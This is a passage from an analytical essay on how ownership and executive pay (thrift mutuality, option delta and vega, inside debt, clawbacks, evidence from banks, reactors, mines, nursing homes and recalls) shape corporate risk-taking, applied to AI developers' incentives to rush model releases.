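| Asset growth, 2003–06 (median) | 8% | 21% | 25% |
| Failed, 2007–13 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The hybrids fell between mutual and stock thrifts on capital, construction lending and growth. They grew almost as fast as stock thrifts, so a shortage of money did not hold them back much, but their construction lending stayed close to that of other mutuals. Only one of the 67 hybrids failed, while about eight would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate.

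That is the best available reason to think control matters separately from access to capital. But the group is small, and a difference of two or three failures would change the result. These mutuals also chose to become hybrids, and some holding companies are a first step towards full conversion. Outside investors held only a minority, so we cannot learn from the hybrids what happens when a mutual's owners sell most of their claim on future profits.

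The limits on capital probably do contribute to mutuals' caution. Balla and colleagues found that mutuals with larger reserves against bad loans failed less often, but found no such pattern among stock thrifts. They suggest that mutuals have a stronger reason to prepare for losses because they cannot easily replace lost capital. Sharma found that in the 1980s and early 1990s, mutuals with more capital added fewer high-risk loans, whereas stock thrifts with more capital added more of them after 1989. Managers seem to be more careful with capital they cannot replace, and may be more willing to spend capital that came from investors. Leading AI developers could hardly build up capital the way mutuals do, because they need far more money than they could save out of profits.

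### The price of caution

Critics have long argued that mutuals are safe because their managers are complacent. Since nobody can dismiss these managers, the critics say, they run the business badly, miss good opportunities and keep the savings for themselves. Rasmusen largely agrees, and adds that an incompetent manager cannot sell the job to a better one and tends to pass it on to a friend or relative. In his model, this waste makes mutuals safer because managers avoid risk to protect their comfortable positions. A reform that made those positions less comfortable would also make managers less cautious.

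The evidence that mutuals are wasteful is mixed. Jahera and colleagues list several studies that found mutual managers spending more than they needed to, and others that found little difference between mutuals and stock thrifts. According to Balla and colleagues, Loretta Mester found that mutuals in California had an inefficient mix of products in 1982, but that by 1991, after a decade of deregulation and stronger competition, stock thrifts were on average less efficient than mutuals.

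Converting did not reliably make thrifts more profitable either. According to *Mutual to stock conversion, information cost, and thrift performance* (1997), thrifts that converted in the 1980s earned very poor long-run returns for investors, mainly because stock ownership added operating costs. Simons found that New England converters' riskier loans brought no higher profits to offset their losses. The converters' return on assets turned negative in 1989, a year before the mutuals' did, and fell much further.

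Rasmusen expected mutuals to disappear gradually because deposit insurance meant savers no longer needed a cautious manager to keep their money safe. The number of mutuals has fallen sharply, partly because some converted to stock ownership, but stock thrifts have disappeared faster in recent years. Balla and colleagues count 388 mutuals among the 547 thrifts that remained at the end of 2024. That is 71%, compared with 64% of their 2006 sample, which left out new and very large thrifts. Credit unions, which are all mutuals, held $2.3 trillion in assets.

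## How pay changes the risks that executives take

Unlike a mutual's managers, executives of listed companies usually hold shares and stock options, so they gain a good deal when a gamble succeeds. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, by a set date. The holder gains the difference if the share price ends above the strike price, and lets the option lapse if it ends below. Boards decide how many shares and options to grant, and economists have tried for decades to find out whether that choice changes how much risk a company takes.

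### Delta and vega

For an executive who holds n shares and m options in a company with N shares in total, delta (exposure to the company's value) and vega (exposure to its volatility) are:

delta = 1,000 × (n + m × Φ(d)) ÷ N

vega = 0.01 × m × S × √T × φ(d)

d = [ln(S ÷ X) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

Here S is the share price, X the strike price, T the number of years until the options expire, r the interest rate and σ the volatility (the standard deviation of the share's annual return). Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. The formulas come from the Black–Scholes model, the usual way to value options, and assume the share pays no dividend. They give delta in dollars per $1,000 of company value and vega in dollars per percentage point of volatility.

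Suppose a company has 10 million shares priced at $100, with a volatility of 40%, and the interest rate is zero. One executive holds 10,000 shares, worth $1 million. Another holds $1 million worth of options to buy shares at $100 in four years. For these options, d is 0.4, Φ(d) is 0.655 and φ(d) is 0.368. Each option is worth $31.08, so the second executive holds about 32,170 of them.

| | 10,000 shares | 32,170 options |
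|---|---|---|
| Value | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delta | 1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $1.00 | 1,000 × 32,170 × 0.655 ÷ 10,000,000 = $2.11 |
| Vega | $0 | 0.01 × 32,170 × 100 × 2 × 0.368 = about $23,700 |

If volatility rose to 50% and the share price stayed at $100, the options would gain about $232,000 in value and the shares would gain nothing. (Debt gives shares a little vega too, but most studies treat it as zero.)

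The options also have more than twice the delta of the shares, which can work against the effect of their vega. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) use the economist Stephen Ross's names for these two effects. The convexity effect encourages risk because the holder gains more from a rise in the share price than they lose from an equal fall. The magnification effect discourages risk because options make the holder's wealth swing more with the share price, which a risk-averse person dislikes.

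Which effect is larger depends on the strike price. Three hypothetical executives each have $1 million outside the company and the logarithmic utility from the release example. The share price stays at $100 if they play safe, and goes to $50 or $150 with equal probability if they gamble. Any options expire straight afterwards. The table gives each executive's total wealth in millions of dollars.

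| Holding | Safe | Price falls to $50 | Price rises to $150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Safe |
| 10,000 options, strike price $100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Gamble |
| 12,500 options, strike price $20 | 2.0 | 1.375 | 2.625 | Safe |

The executive with a strike price of $100 has nothing to lose and gambles. The executive with a strike price of $20 dislikes the gamble even more than the shareholder does. Both value the safe choice at 0.693, but the executive values the gamble at 0.642 and the shareholder values it at 0.661. Options that encouraged gambles when the board granted them can therefore encourage caution once the share price has risen far above the strike price.

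All else equal, a higher vega always makes risk more attractive to executives, while a higher delta can make it more or less attractive. Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and Taylor (2013) applied this distinction to financial misreporting, which can raise the share price but adds the risk of exposure. They found that misreporting was more common where vega was high, and that delta explained little once they controlled for vega.

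### How much executives have at stake

*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) contains the best-known estimate of delta, and one of the oldest. It found that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate includes salary, bonuses, options, shares and the risk of dismissal, and covers large American companies between 1974 and 1986. An executive who wasted $1 million of the company's money would lose only $3,250, and Jensen and Murphy concluded that companies paid their leaders like bureaucrats.

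In the release example, however, a risk-neutral leader preferred to rush once delta passed 50 cents. A stake too small to stop an executive from buying an unnecessary jet can still influence a decision about the whole company.

*Executive Compensation*, a survey by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), gives later estimates that count only shares and options, which provide most of the incentive. At companies in the S&P 500 index, the median chief executive's delta doubled from $3.70 in 1992 to $7.40 in 2002, mostly because of options, and had fallen to $3.40 by 2014. The median delta that year was higher at medium-sized listed companies ($6.10) and small ones ($12.60), because leaders of smaller companies tend to own larger percentages of them.

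Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman objected in 1998 that these low figures hide how much money executives have at stake. They proposed measuring how much an executive's wealth changes when the company's value changes by 1%. By 2014, the median S&P 500 chief executive had shares and options equivalent to a $67 million shareholding, up from $19 million in 1992, adjusted for inflation. A 10% fall in the share price would cost that executive $6.7 million.

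According to the survey, the right measure of a leader's stake depends on the decision. The percentage stake matters for a decision like wasting money on a jet, which costs the same at a small company as at a large one. If a restructuring adds 1% to a company's value, the gain is worth more at a larger company, so the dollar stake matters. Releasing a developer's main model is more like the restructuring, so a leader with a tiny percentage of a very large developer could care a great deal about the outcome.

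### Separating cause from choice

Companies with high-vega executives tend to be riskier, but this alone does not show that the pay caused the risk. Boards may grant more options when a company has risky projects worth pursuing. Differences between executives may also explain part of the link. Coles, in *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance*, found that lasting differences between managers accounted for 60% of the explained variation in vega. He interprets this part of vega as a sign of each manager's risk aversion.

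In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) estimated pay and company policy together, so that each could affect the other. They found that higher vega led to more spending on research and development, less on plant and equipment, a narrower range of businesses and more debt. Riskier policies in turn led boards to set a higher vega and a lower delta. Separating these two effects requires factors that affect either pay or policy but not both. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that Coles, Daniel and Naveen had to assume that a company's business environment does not affect which projects it picks.

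Other economists studied outside events that changed executives' circumstances. In the mid-1990s, Delaware courts made it easier for companies incorporated there to resist hostile takeovers. Executives who are less afraid of a takeover can run a company more cautiously without risking their jobs. Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, found that managers responded by lowering their companies' risk by 6%, mainly where the chief executive's vega was low. In an earlier version, Low (2006) estimated that risk fell by more than 10% at low-vega companies.

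Low concludes that the new caution reduced the companies' value, and boards responded by giving managers stronger incentives to take risks. We cannot tell from Low's figures whether anyone outside the companies benefited from the caution.

### What executives did when a chemical turned out to cause cancer

Gormley and colleagues used a more sudden event, the addition of a chemical to the US government's National Toxicology Program list of substances that cause cancer. After a chemical is listed, companies whose workers have already handled it may face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and new regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated that a typical legal liability of this kind would cost about 5% of a company's assets, enough to make the median exposed company 30 times as likely to fall into financial distress.

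The study covers 32 additions to the list after 1983. It treats a company as exposed if at least 5% of the workers in its industry had been in contact with the newly listed chemical. Since nobody expected the additions, boards could not have set earlier pay with them in mind. Gormley and colleagues could therefore compare how executives with different existing levels of vega responded over the next three years.

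The variance of exposed companies' share returns rose by about 0.10 on average, and the rise was 50% larger where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. Executives with high vega cut debt and research spending less, built up less cash and bought fewer companies in other lines of business. They did less to offset the new risk because a less volatile share price would have reduced the value of their options.

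A particular kind of executive might both accept more stock options and react less to danger. Gormley and colleagues found that the results held after they allowed for lasting differences between managers and for characteristics such as age and time in the job, though no such check can cover everything. They studied financial responses rather than what happened to the workers, so their results show how executives protected the company after the discovery.

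Boards reduced the delta and vega of new grants almost immediately, but existing holdings were so large that executives' total delta and vega took three to five years to fall significantly. A pay package can therefore keep influencing a leader's decisions long after the conditions that justified it have changed.

### The accounting change that made options expensive

Until 2005, American companies could grant options with a strike price equal to the current share price and record no expense. An accounting rule, FAS 123R, then required them to record the options' fair value as an expense. The rule made options look more expensive without changing what they were worth. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, used this change to test what happens when companies grant fewer options.

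Options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options most, and the cuts were largely unrelated to how much a company might benefit from risk-taking. Vega fell significantly while delta changed only modestly, because boards replaced options with restricted shares, bonuses and long-term awards. If vega drives risk, risk should have fallen too, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that it did in companies' investment, financing or overall riskiness.

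This result conflicts with those of Low and of Gormley and colleagues, probably in large part because of the accounting change. The change affected every company at once, so Hayes and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Companies had also known for years that the change was likely, and more than a hundred had started to report options as an expense by 2002.

Some of the awards that replaced options resembled them, such as performance-vesting shares, which pay nothing below a target and more above it. *Performance-Vesting Provisions in Executive Compensation* (Bettis, Bizjak and colleagues, 2016) reports that the proportion of large American companies using such awards rose from 20% in 1998 to 70% in 2012, and that the performance conditions significantly affect the awards' delta and vega. An estimate of vega that counts only ordinary options would therefore exaggerate how much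 the incentive to take risks fell.

Two later papers used the same rule and found an effect. Pryshchepa, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, reports that total company risk fell by 8%, and that executives became more inclined to play safe where nothing replaced the lost incentive. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* studies oil and gas producers, which can hedge, or use contracts to protect themselves against falling prices. Producers that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the rule. The paper compares them with producers that had never used options or had already been reporting them as an expense, a baseline that Hayes and colleagues lacked.

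### Larger grants at arbitrary times

Shue and Townsend studied the effect of giving executives more options, which raises delta and vega together. Boards often set option grants for about two years at a time. A fixed-value plan gives an executive options worth the same amount each year, while a fixed-number plan gives the same number of options each year. In an example from Shue and Townsend, an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20% a year.

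| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Fixed number | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.44 million |

When share prices rise across an industry, executives on fixed-number plans automatically get more valuable grants than those on fixed-value plans. Neither the executives nor their boards do anything to cause this. Shue and Townsend compared how companies with each type of plan responded to the same industry returns.

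They also made a comparison using only fixed-value plans, where grants tend to jump at the start of a new cycle. They used the length of each executive's previous cycle to predict when the next would start, so that early renegotiation would not distort the result. In the predicted years, volatility rose when grants increased and did not change significantly when grants stayed level or fell. If some other event in the cycle, such as a product launch, were responsible, volatility should have risen in both cases.

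The two methods produced similar estimates. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8–4.2%. For a typical company, this would be a rise from 29% a year to about 30%. So for average grants in these years, convexity outweighed magnification.

Nearly half of the increase came from borrowing. More debt makes shares more volatile even if the company's products stay the same. Shue and Townsend found no statistically significant change in investment, so the study is weaker evidence about product decisions than its headline figure suggests. Debt can still affect those decisions indirectly, because it makes owners keener to rush, as in the release example. Shue and Townsend also found tentative signs of a stronger effect in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change risk besides borrowing.

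Commenting on an earlier draft, Gormley and colleagues say this design works only if boards choose the type or length of a plan without considering the consequences. Shue and Townsend reply that only the timing of the increases needs to be arbitrary. They also tested years when the same executives were on neither plan, and found that the two groups responded to industry returns in almost the same way.

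Together, the studies make it likely that vega increases the volatility of a company's shares. They are much less informative about delta. Low, Hayes and colleagues, and Gormley and colleagues all found no significant link between delta and company risk, as one would expect if delta's two effects roughly cancel.

Vega also increases some types of risk more than others. *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* finds that it mainly increases risks that the company shares with the whole market, which an executive can offset with other investments. Risks specific to the company are harder to offset. A failed product launch is one of these, so vega may encourage gambling on a launch less than the results on total volatility imply. However, *Swinging for the fences* finds that chief executives paid heavily in options made large investments with extreme results,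 and that big losses outnumbered big gains. We would not expect more big losses than big gains if options only corrected excessive caution.

### Bank chief executives in the financial crisis

After the 2008 crash, many politicians and economists blamed bankers' pay. They argued that bonuses and options had rewarded short-term profits, and that executives with more of their own money in the bank would have taken more care. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this argument on 95 American banks, using the chief executives' holdings at the end of 2006.

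These chief executives already had a lot to lose, with a median stake worth $36 million, according to *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (2009), an earlier summary of the research. Yet banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. When the executive's dollar gain from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's share return in 2007–08 was 9.6 percentage points lower and its return on equity in 2008 was 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others.

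Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they believed shareholders would welcome, and that the risks turned out badly. If the executives had foreseen the crash, they would have had reason to sell their shares, but the two found no sign that they did so in 2007 or 2008. Most of the executives suffered enormous losses.

Deposit insurance may help explain the result. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that it can make additional risk profitable for a bank's shareholders, and a larger stake then gives the executive more reason to take that risk. The study can't establish that this happened, because a bank's losses in one crisis only imperfectly reflect the risks it took beforehand. But the result does make it hard to argue that giving bankers more shares would have prevented the crisis.

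Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, looked further back, at the top five executives of Bear Stearns and of Lehman Brothers from 2000 until the investment banks collapsed in 2008. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Each sum was more than the team's holdings had been worth at the start of the period. The executives lost heavily on the shares they still held in 2008 but made a large net gain over the whole period, much like the thrift owners who had paid themselves dividends before their gamble failed.

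Those sales do not prove that the executives expected a collapse, but selling shares changes incentives whatever the seller expects. In the release example, one leader had wealth of 1 outside the company and a stake worth 1, and chose to wait. If that leader first sells 60% of the stake, the leader is no richer but now has 1.6 outside the company and only 0.4 in it. Rushing then scores 0.6989 and waiting 0.6981, so the leader rushes.

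High pay at risky banks may also have an innocent explanation. *Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2015) starts from the fact that risk-averse people want compensation for uncertain pay. In a common model, the extra pay they need equals half their risk aversion times the variance of their income. Suppose an executive has a $10 million stake and a risk aversion of 0.1 per million dollars. If the share price has a volatility of 20%, the stake's standard deviation is $2 million, and the executive needs ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2 million dollars, or $200,000, in extra pay. At a volatility of 40%, the executive needs $800,000.

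Total pay should therefore be higher at riskier firms even if pay has no influence on risk. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in finance. Among firms of similar size, those that paid executives more had more volatile shares and more exposure to subprime mortgages. A large pay package at a volatile company is weak evidence that the package led its leader to take more risks. Evidence about the form of the pay, and about what happens when it changes, is more useful.

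### Making executives share the losses

If shares and options give executives too much of the gain and too little of the loss, boards or lawmakers can add something that executives lose when things go badly. One candidate is inside debt, meaning pensions and deferred pay that executives at least partly forfeit if the company fails.

In the deposit example, a thrift has assets of 100 and owes 95. An executive with 1% of the shares would gain from the gamble, because it would raise the average value of that stake from 0.05 to 0.125. In a variation, the thrift also owes the executive 0.95 in deferred pay, which ranks equally with deposits but is uninsured.

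| | Carry on | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Deferred pay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The executive now holds 1% of both the thrift's debt and its equity, and so loses from any gamble that loses money overall. With these odds, a smaller amount of deferred pay would also make the executive refuse the gamble, as long as it is above 0.57.

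Many executives already have some inside debt, such as pensions. The survey *Executive Compensation* reports that pensions make up an average of 23% of American chief executives' wealth in their companies, with a median of 15%. *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* combined executives' inside debt, stock and options into one measure of how their wealth responds to volatility, and this explained companies' risk choices better than vega alone. Investors also seem to expect inside debt to affect risk-taking. Wei and Yermack (2011) found that when American companies first had to publish details of executives' inside debt in 2007, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies where it was large.

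Inside debt aligns an executive's interests with those of lenders, not bystanders. Enough of it would make the leader in the release example wait, but only because the bad outcome there destroys the company. If a release harmed outsiders but left the developer solvent, the leader would still collect the deferred pay in full.

Long holding periods cover more risks, because shares lose value when bad news emerges even if the company survives. *Executive Compensation* gives the example of Unilever, which required its chief executive to keep shares worth at least five times salary for a year after retirement and half that amount for a second year. A leader who must hold shares after leaving can't profit from a problem that stays hidden until the next leader takes over. But the requirement also ties more of the leader's wealth to the share price, so it doesn't discourage harm that the share price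 never reflects.

Boards can also use a clawback to recover money they have already paid. Barclays recovered £300 million of staff bonuses in 2013 after fines for manipulating interest rates and mis-selling insurance. In 2011, American regulators recovered $2.8 million from a former chief executive of CSK Auto after an accounting fraud, although they had not charged him personally. Recovering money can be difficult if the executive has spent it or given it to a relative. Companies can avoid this problem by using malus, which means holding back a bonus and cancelling it if bad performance comes to light.

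Both tools depend heavily on what triggers them. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 makes listed companies recover bonuses they based on misstated accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. It doesn't apply to a legal but reckless product decision. A company could write a clawback that covered serious safety failures, but someone would have to decide what counted as one. Boards usually keep that decision for themselves, and a board that approved a release may be reluctant to punish the leader for it.

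Directors might be more careful if they owned shares and so could lose money themselves. *Director Compensation* (2025), a specialist blog's account of research on more than 5,000 companies from 2008 to 2021, reports that share-price crashes were less likely where directors owned more shares. The strength of the link varied with the company and its board. The results for bank chief executives point the opposite way. Directors who expect trouble may also avoid buying shares, which could explain the link.

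All these schemes assume that money strongly influences top executives. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, in *CEO Compensation*, surveyed directors and investors, who ranked intrinsic motivation and reputation above incentive pay as motivators of chief executives. If the respondents are right, a clawback may work partly through public disgrace, and a leader who believes in winning a race may accept a large financial penalty rather than lose time.

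Personal liability puts the rest of an executive's wealth at risk, as well as their pay. Its effects are hard to study today because few executives face it, but *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a natural experiment from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could owe money personally if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law changed. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

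Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and broke lending rules more often. They were also more likely to keep renewing bad loans instead of admitting the loss. In the depression that began in 1873, they lost more capital and more deposits. The difference was greatest where the wife was much richer than the husband, since the law protected the largest share of the couple's wealth there. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no higher investment in counties where bankers had gained this protection, although opponents of personal liability often argue that it discourages useful investment.

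## Whether the findings carry over to physical and public harm

The studies of thrifts, insurers and executives mostly measure financial outcomes, such as failed firms, bad loans and volatile share prices. Hurried AI development could also injure people or disrupt public services, and owners may not treat those harms as they treat financial losses. Finance and AI differ in several ways that affect the prediction, not all in the same direction.

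### How AI differs from finance

The insurer that paid for thrifts' failed gambles collected premiums, had a stake in each thrift's condition and could press for its closure. Nobody plays that role for people harmed by an AI model. A developer can also harm outsiders while staying solvent and profitable, whereas thrift owners could pass on losses only after their own capital was gone. We should therefore expect more risk-shifting at developers than at banks, even at developers with plenty of money. This difference also weakens the case for firms without shareholders, because the fear of losing a comfortable job, which kept mutuals' managers careful, doesn't prevent harm that never threatens the firm.

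Ownership should affect risk-taking more at AI developers than at banks, because close supervision limits what any owner can do and developers face much less of it. Bank examiners check loans, enforce minimum capital and can force out managers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to manage many AI risks have relied on developers' voluntary self-governance, alongside regulation aimed at the same companies.

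Losses on a bad construction loan usually appear within a few years, but an AI developer could take a small risk of catastrophe many times before one occurred. If each year of hurried work carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a leader who stayed for five years would have a 95% chance of leaving before one occurred. Outsiders would also learn slowly, because thirty releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of more than 9% per release. Slow feedback increases the danger under every form of ownership, especially where leaders can sell their shares early. It also makes clawbacks and deferred pay less effective, because they work only if the harm is discovered while the pay can still be withheld or recovered.

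The last difference is that AI developers race each other. Moving into construction lending widened a thrift's range of possible outcomes, but the thrift could usually have stayed out and survived. A developer that waits may lose its market. In the release example, a cautious leader with wealth of 1 outside the company and a 1% stake preferred waiting, which scored 0.698, to rushing, which scored 0.670. If rivals cut the waiting developer's value from 100 to 80, the score for waiting falls to ln 1.81 = 0.593, and the leader rushes because that is now below the score for rushing.

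Fear of failure can make a developer hurry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the most obvious threat to a loss-making AI start-up's survival is probably falling behind competitors, because a huge liability claim is rare and uncertain. The research on vega is a poor guide here, since a leader who dislikes volatility may still want to be first.

### Nuclear reactors and coal mines

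Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accident would cost far more than the owner could pay. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities could recover most of their costs from customers, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor that was shut. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day offline costs its owner 1,000 × 24 × $30 = $720,000.

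*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that utilities kept. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects of nationwide trends and lasting differences between plants. Hausman found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Hausman's summary for a London School of Economics blog (2014) reports fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced much more electricity, which might have been expected to lead to more accidents.

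In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they regarded as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant before 2008, or over the full period when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is therefore in doubt, but neither side found that the profit-seeking owners made reactors less safe.

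Even that modest conclusion may not extend to a meltdown. Hausman could measure only smaller events and had to presume that they rise and fall with the risk of disaster. She also warns that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. Her explanation relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants, because the threat of a shutdown makes carelessness expensive. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some evidence that scrutiny helps. It found that reactors that went through longer reviews for their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other factors.

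The evidence from coal mining is much more worrying. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 American mines and tracked individual mines as they moved between private and stock-market ownership. When a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner went public, violations that inspectors linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average. The riskiest everyday practices did not become more common. Output per hour rose by 13.2%, which would add about $3.19 million a year to the average mine's profit if wages and hours stayed the same. The extra violations came mainly from the mines with the largest productivity gains.

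The effect appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that managers of listed companies then struggle to convince distant shareholders that low profits are due to bad luck, so they accept risks that will probably not materialise. They also found that when the safety regulator's local office moved much farther away, violations rose at listed companies' mines but not at privately held ones, as one would expect if ownership matters more when supervision is weaker.

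Whether a mine's owner was publicly listed was not random, although the mines showed no trend in safety or productivity before they changed hands. Some of the private owners lived near their mines and may have cared about their neighbours, which would make them unlike most investors in private AI companies. Disclosure seems to improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues, who found that safety improved and productivity fell after a US law required companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports.

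### Private equity in workplaces and nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. If a strong profit motive always damaged safety, their takeovers should have similar effects everywhere.

Private equity buyouts appear to have made ordinary workplaces safer. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) linked 244 buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from factories, shops and other sites, and compared these sites with others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison sites, a drop of 11.1–15.0%.

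Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations after the buyouts, which suggests that the fall in reported injuries was not just underreporting. The fall also did not come from closing down dangerous work, since job cuts were concentrated at sites with few injuries. The new owners had a financial reason to improve safety, because companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to go public, usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Injuries fell less after buyouts that left companies with more debt, though that estimate is less precise.

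The result was the reverse in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay patients between 2000 and 2017, when private equity firms bought 1,674 homes. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed that the death rate during the stay or the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average. This comparison understates the harm because the acquired homes had begun to admit healthier patients.

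Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using the distance between patients' homes and nursing homes. People tend to choose a nearby nursing home, so where they live affects whether they choose one owned by private equity. This distance was unrelated to the patients' measured health risks. From this comparison, they estimated that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11%, or roughly one or two extra deaths per 100 patients.

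Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, provided 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients, while lower-risk patients accounted for the extra deaths. Some patients may have benefited slightly. The study could not fully correct for how private equity firms chose which homes to buy.

The two results may differ because owners lose more money when workers are injured than when nursing home patients are harmed. Injured workers miss shifts, and violations bring fines. Nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from government, and patients choose largely by distance and respond little to published quality ratings, so poor care may not reduce their revenue much. Quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older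 people. Another study that Gupta and colleagues describe found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Debt may also explain part of the contrast, since interest payments at the acquired homes more than tripled.

### Stock options and unsafe products

Pay may influence product safety too. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak on 386 chief executives of listed companies that make food, medical devices and other products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers averaged the share of each executive's pay that came from stock options over two years, then counted product recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and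 had more of them.

The link was weaker for executives who had been in the job longer, and founders were "more or less immune". Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, suggests that founders may be more careful because they usually own many shares and feel that their reputations depend on the company. The main result therefore may not apply directly to AI developers still run by their founders. But those founders may be less careful if they fear that a rival will take the whole market first, which a food company's founder does not usually fear.

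This is weaker evidence than the nursing-home study. Boards may grant more options at companies that launch many new products, and those companies would have more recalls however they paid their chief executives. A recall can also be the responsible decision, and a company that hides a defect will have fewer recalls. Wowak and colleagues did not study ordinary or restricted shares, so their result is not evidence about leaders who hold those instead.

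### Applying the pattern to AI harms

Across these industries, profit-seeking owners protected people when accidents were expensive for the owners, and often failed to when the harm was hard to see or somebody else paid. An owner's expected cost from an accident can be written as:

owner's cost = lost profit + chance of having to pay × the smaller of the damages and the firm's assets

An owner has a financial reason to buy a precaution when it costs less than the expected losses it saves the owner. The closer the owner comes to paying for all of the harm, the more we can rely on profit to produce safety.

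Among AI failures, outages most closely resemble those in the studies. Business customers notice a failed service within minutes and can demand refunds or switch supplier. Frequent mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing facts, also put buyers off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition should lead developers to invest heavily in preventing such failures, because a more reliable product sells better. An ordinary corporation may prevent them at least as well as a developer with a charitable mission, much as the independent reactor owners did no worse than regulated utilities.

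For misuse, nursing homes are the better comparison. When nobody can trace a crime to the model used in it, the developer keeps the criminal's subscription fee. Stricter filters would also turn away some honest customers. A well-publicised case could damage the developer's reputation, but some of that damage would fall on competitors, who have no control over the developer's filters.

A developer's incentive to prevent security breaches depends on what an intruder would take. It has strong commercial reasons to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to compete with it. Its owners would not bear most of the harm if the thief used the model for attacks instead, so they might pay for enough security to stop a commercial rival but not a hostile government. Customers whose data leaks can sue or leave, but only if someone discovers the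 leak.

The profit motive protects people least from catastrophes, because the damages could far exceed any developer's assets and years without an accident are weak evidence of safety. The coal mine findings are worrying here because the listed companies increased the risks that rarely materialise.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 types of risk, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different thresholds. The probabilities are opinions rather than measured frequencies. The experts considered AI users and the public most exposed, and developers and governments most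 responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch misaligns incentives.

### Could insurers price an AI catastrophe?

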